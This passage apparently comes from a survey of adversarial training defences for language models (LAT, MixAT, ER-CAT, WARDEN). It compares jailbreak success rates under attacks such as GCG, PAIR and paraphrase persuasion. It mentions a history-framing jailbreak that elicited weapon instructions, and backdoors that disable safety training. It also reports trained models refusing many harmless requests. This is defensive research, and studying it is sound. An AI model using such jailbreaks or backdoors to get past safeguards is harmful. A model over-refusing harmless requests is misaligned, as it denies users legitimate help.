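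Hidden-layer perturbations made a clearer difference to backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. Sheshadri and colleagues failed to remove these backdoors from five models with ordinary preference training, but succeeded in all five when they added targeted LAT. They still found jailbreaks by hand, such as getting the Llama 3 model to explain how to make a weapon by phrasing the request as a question about 20th-century history.

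### Combining paraphrases with perturbed embeddings

Dékány and colleagues suspected that CAT fails against fluent attacks because it searches only around the original wording. Their method, MixAT, first rewrites the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, the perturbation set is

$$\{x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\}.$$

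Half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the original requests. A variant called DualAT also uses both kinds of attack but never combines them in the same example.

Dékány and colleagues tested each model on 40 HarmBench prompts with direct requests and six kinds of attack, including PAP, the source of MixAT's paraphrases. They also counted how many prompts at least one of the seven could break, which comes closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve. These are the results for Zephyr:

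| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any of the seven | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
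| MixAT with GCG texts | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack, but other attacks succeeded on more than three-quarters of the prompts. Training on paraphrases protected against attacks that training on embedding perturbations missed, and vice versa. Combining the two in the same example worked better than alternating between them. MixAT took about eight GPU-hours, less than CAT, because it ran for fewer steps. Using GCG texts for a tenth of the training mix made training take almost eight times as long.

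On the other models, MixAT's robustness came with more refusals:

| Model | Any attack: undefended | Any attack: CAT | Any attack: MixAT | XSTest answered: CAT | XSTest answered: MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

Before training, all three had answered at least 98% of the XSTest requests. MixAT's multiple-choice scores stayed close to the originals, so these scores were again a poor measure of over-refusal. A model that refuses more than half of these requests would frustrate many users. Dékány and colleagues describe MixAT's advantage in terms of a "robustness-accuracy tradeoff", which leaves out a large part of the usefulness lost in training.

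LAT performed worse in these tests than in Sheshadri and colleagues' own. For 40.0% of the prompts, at least one attack succeeded against their released Llama 3 model. When Dékány and colleagues trained their own version with the published code, the figure was 67.5%. Zephyr models trained with LAT either remained easy to attack or lost much of their general ability.

When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks against the original model, instead of generating new ones as the model changed, the share of prompts that at least one attack could break rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. Ivgi and Berant also found that fresh attacks worked better for training classifiers, but SecPO's saved attacks remained effective.

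MixAT and CAT leave the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learn two small matrices, $A$ and $B$. The final weights are $W_0 + \lambda AB$, with $\lambda = 1$. Developers can change $\lambda$ after training to adjust the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. For MixAT on Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. With values above 1, models trained with either method refused many more requests.

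### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang (2026) measured the loss of usefulness in another way in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, which appeared in April. They had a language model compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of Davinci003, the early OpenAI model. They also introduced ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the embedding matrix:

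$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2.$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and $\bar\sigma$ is their mean. The penalty makes the stretching more even.

| Model | GCG success: none | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: none | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.86% | 36.66% | 65.13% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 90.96% | 15.76% | 29.09% |
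| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.70% | 67.51% | 65.76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.14% | 77.07% | 74.06% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 63.96% | 41.75% | 40.37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 85.99% | 45.71% | 29.74% |

CAT lowered every model's win rate, Mistral's by 75 points. On Vicuna, ER-CAT recovered most of the loss, but PAIR's success rate rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, ER-CAT improved robustness but lowered the win rate by up to three points. It made little difference on Gemma. On Llama 3.1, it lowered the win rate by another 16 points, and the success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

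ER-CAT's improvement over CAT may come from a lower weight on the safety loss rather than from the penalty. Fu and Wang set this weight to 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and lowering it could by itself preserve usefulness while reducing robustness somewhat. They varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0 and found no clear effect, which they attribute to the optimizer. They didn't report a run with the lower weight and no penalty, which would have separated the effects of the two changes.

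### A theorem about the radius

ER-CAT comes from a theorem about why perturbing embeddings should help against attacks on the input. It uses the same simplified model as Fu and colleagues' theorem on suffix length, a linear transformer that solves regression problems from $N$ example pairs, but adds a trainable embedding matrix. During training, the attacker moves the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, the attacker moves the last $M$ input vectors themselves by up to $\rho$. The expected error under the test attack is then at most

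$$O\!\left(\frac{\left(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. With the singular values held fixed, a larger training radius lowers the bound. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, for example, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the first term, but raising it to 0.05 lowers it by less than 0.001%. A small radius matters only if the smallest singular value is also small.

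The theorem fits the results for FreeLB++, where longer perturbations gave more robustness, but it proves much less than Fu and Wang suggest when they write that it "clearly explains" why CAT works. An upper bound on the error can fall while the error stays the same or rises. Training with a larger radius may also change the singular values, and the $O(1)$ term doesn't shrink. The proof assumes a special starting point for the parameters and minimizes an upper bound on the training loss instead of the loss itself. Both attacks move vectors continuously, so the theorem doesn't cover the jump from perturbed embeddings to real tokens, which is the main thing to explain.

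Their formula for the trained model also gives reason for caution, because with a fixed embedding matrix, the model's prediction shrinks towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows, whatever the input. No attack can change the output of a model that always predicts zero, but such a model is useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

### WARDEN: more weight for the hardest examples

CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over all harmful examples, so a few requests that remain easy to exploit may have little influence. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) replace the average with a formula that emphasizes high losses. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the examples, their method, WARDEN, minimizes

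$$\tau \log\left(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/\tau}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If $\tau$ is 10, they receive 45% and 55% of the weight in the next update. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the harder one receives 98%. One version of WARDEN learns $\tau$ along with the model's parameters, and another calculates the best value at each step.

In tests on four models, published in May 2026, WARDEN usually lowered the average success rate across direct harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The largest drop was on Mistral trained with CAPO, from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless requests the model answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr trained with CAPO, the average attack success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. With one version of WARDEN,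 Llama 3 trained with CAT resisted every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%. With the other version, it still answered all of them, but the average attack success rate fell only from 6.3% to 4.5%.

The tests again used 40 prompts, and they omitted PAIR and TAP, fluent attacks of the kind that had often defeated CAT. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasizing the hardest known examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

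### Do the gains hold up in other tests?

Four papers measured GCG's success rate before and after CAT, with noticeably different results:

| Model | Xhonneux and colleagues | Dékány and colleagues | Fu and Wang | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75.0% → 5.0% | 85.0% → 5.0% | – | 77.5% → 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | – | 74.6% → 7.4% | 87.5% → 32.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5.0% | – | 41.0% → 23.6% | 32.5% → 30.0% |

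The benefit is large in every test of Zephyr and Mistral. On Llama 2, it ranges from 2.5 points, or one prompt, to 37.5 points. Some of the variation comes from retraining, since Fu and Wang used looser cut-offs and a newer version of Mistral. But Zhang and colleagues tested the publicly released CAT models for Zephyr and Llama 2.

Results for PAIR are even less stable, and they are not enough to rank these defences reliably against it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR had a success rate of 60% against R2D2 and 10% against the CAT version of Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues found 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the CAT model. PAIR uses another language model to write its prompts, so the choice of that model and chance may both affect the results.

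*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, February 2026) reports that simple rewording, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it, can still defeat adversarially trained models. The team, which included two of CAT's creators, attributes this to training data that covers too few of the ways people phrase requests. Their method uses a second language model to generate varied prompts and replies, then applies CAT-style perturbations to them. They report much higher robustness than earlier methods achieved.

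A defence can also look strong because nobody has designed an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks tailored to 12 well-known defences of various kinds, all of which were fully or substantially broken. It criticizes the common practice of testing defences on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. Most of the attacks in the CAT and MixAT papers are a better test because they search against the defended model, but they were designed for other models. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried one stronger method, a simple adaptive attack that succeeded every time against ordinary Phi-3-Mini but never against the CAT and CAPO versions. The position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that the field may repeat the history of image classifiers, where better attacks overturned many promising results.

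Other researchers are working on the side effects and efficiency of this training. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds a correction after training to help the model distinguish harmful requests from ones that only look harmful. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes hidden-layer training more efficient, but its tests cover classifiers built from language models, not models that write replies.

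None of these methods withstands an attacker who can change the embeddings freely. Xhonneux and colleagues broke all their models once they removed the limit on the perturbation. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports the same for every defence it tested, and the successful perturbations hardly changed the length or direction of the embeddings. To compare defences, the researchers had to restrict the attack to a fraction of the embedding's dimensions, such as 112 of 3,584. Casper and colleagues say they never aimed to resist such an attacker and use perturbations only as a training tool. That is reasonable for a model that users can reach only through text, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can perturb its embeddings directly.
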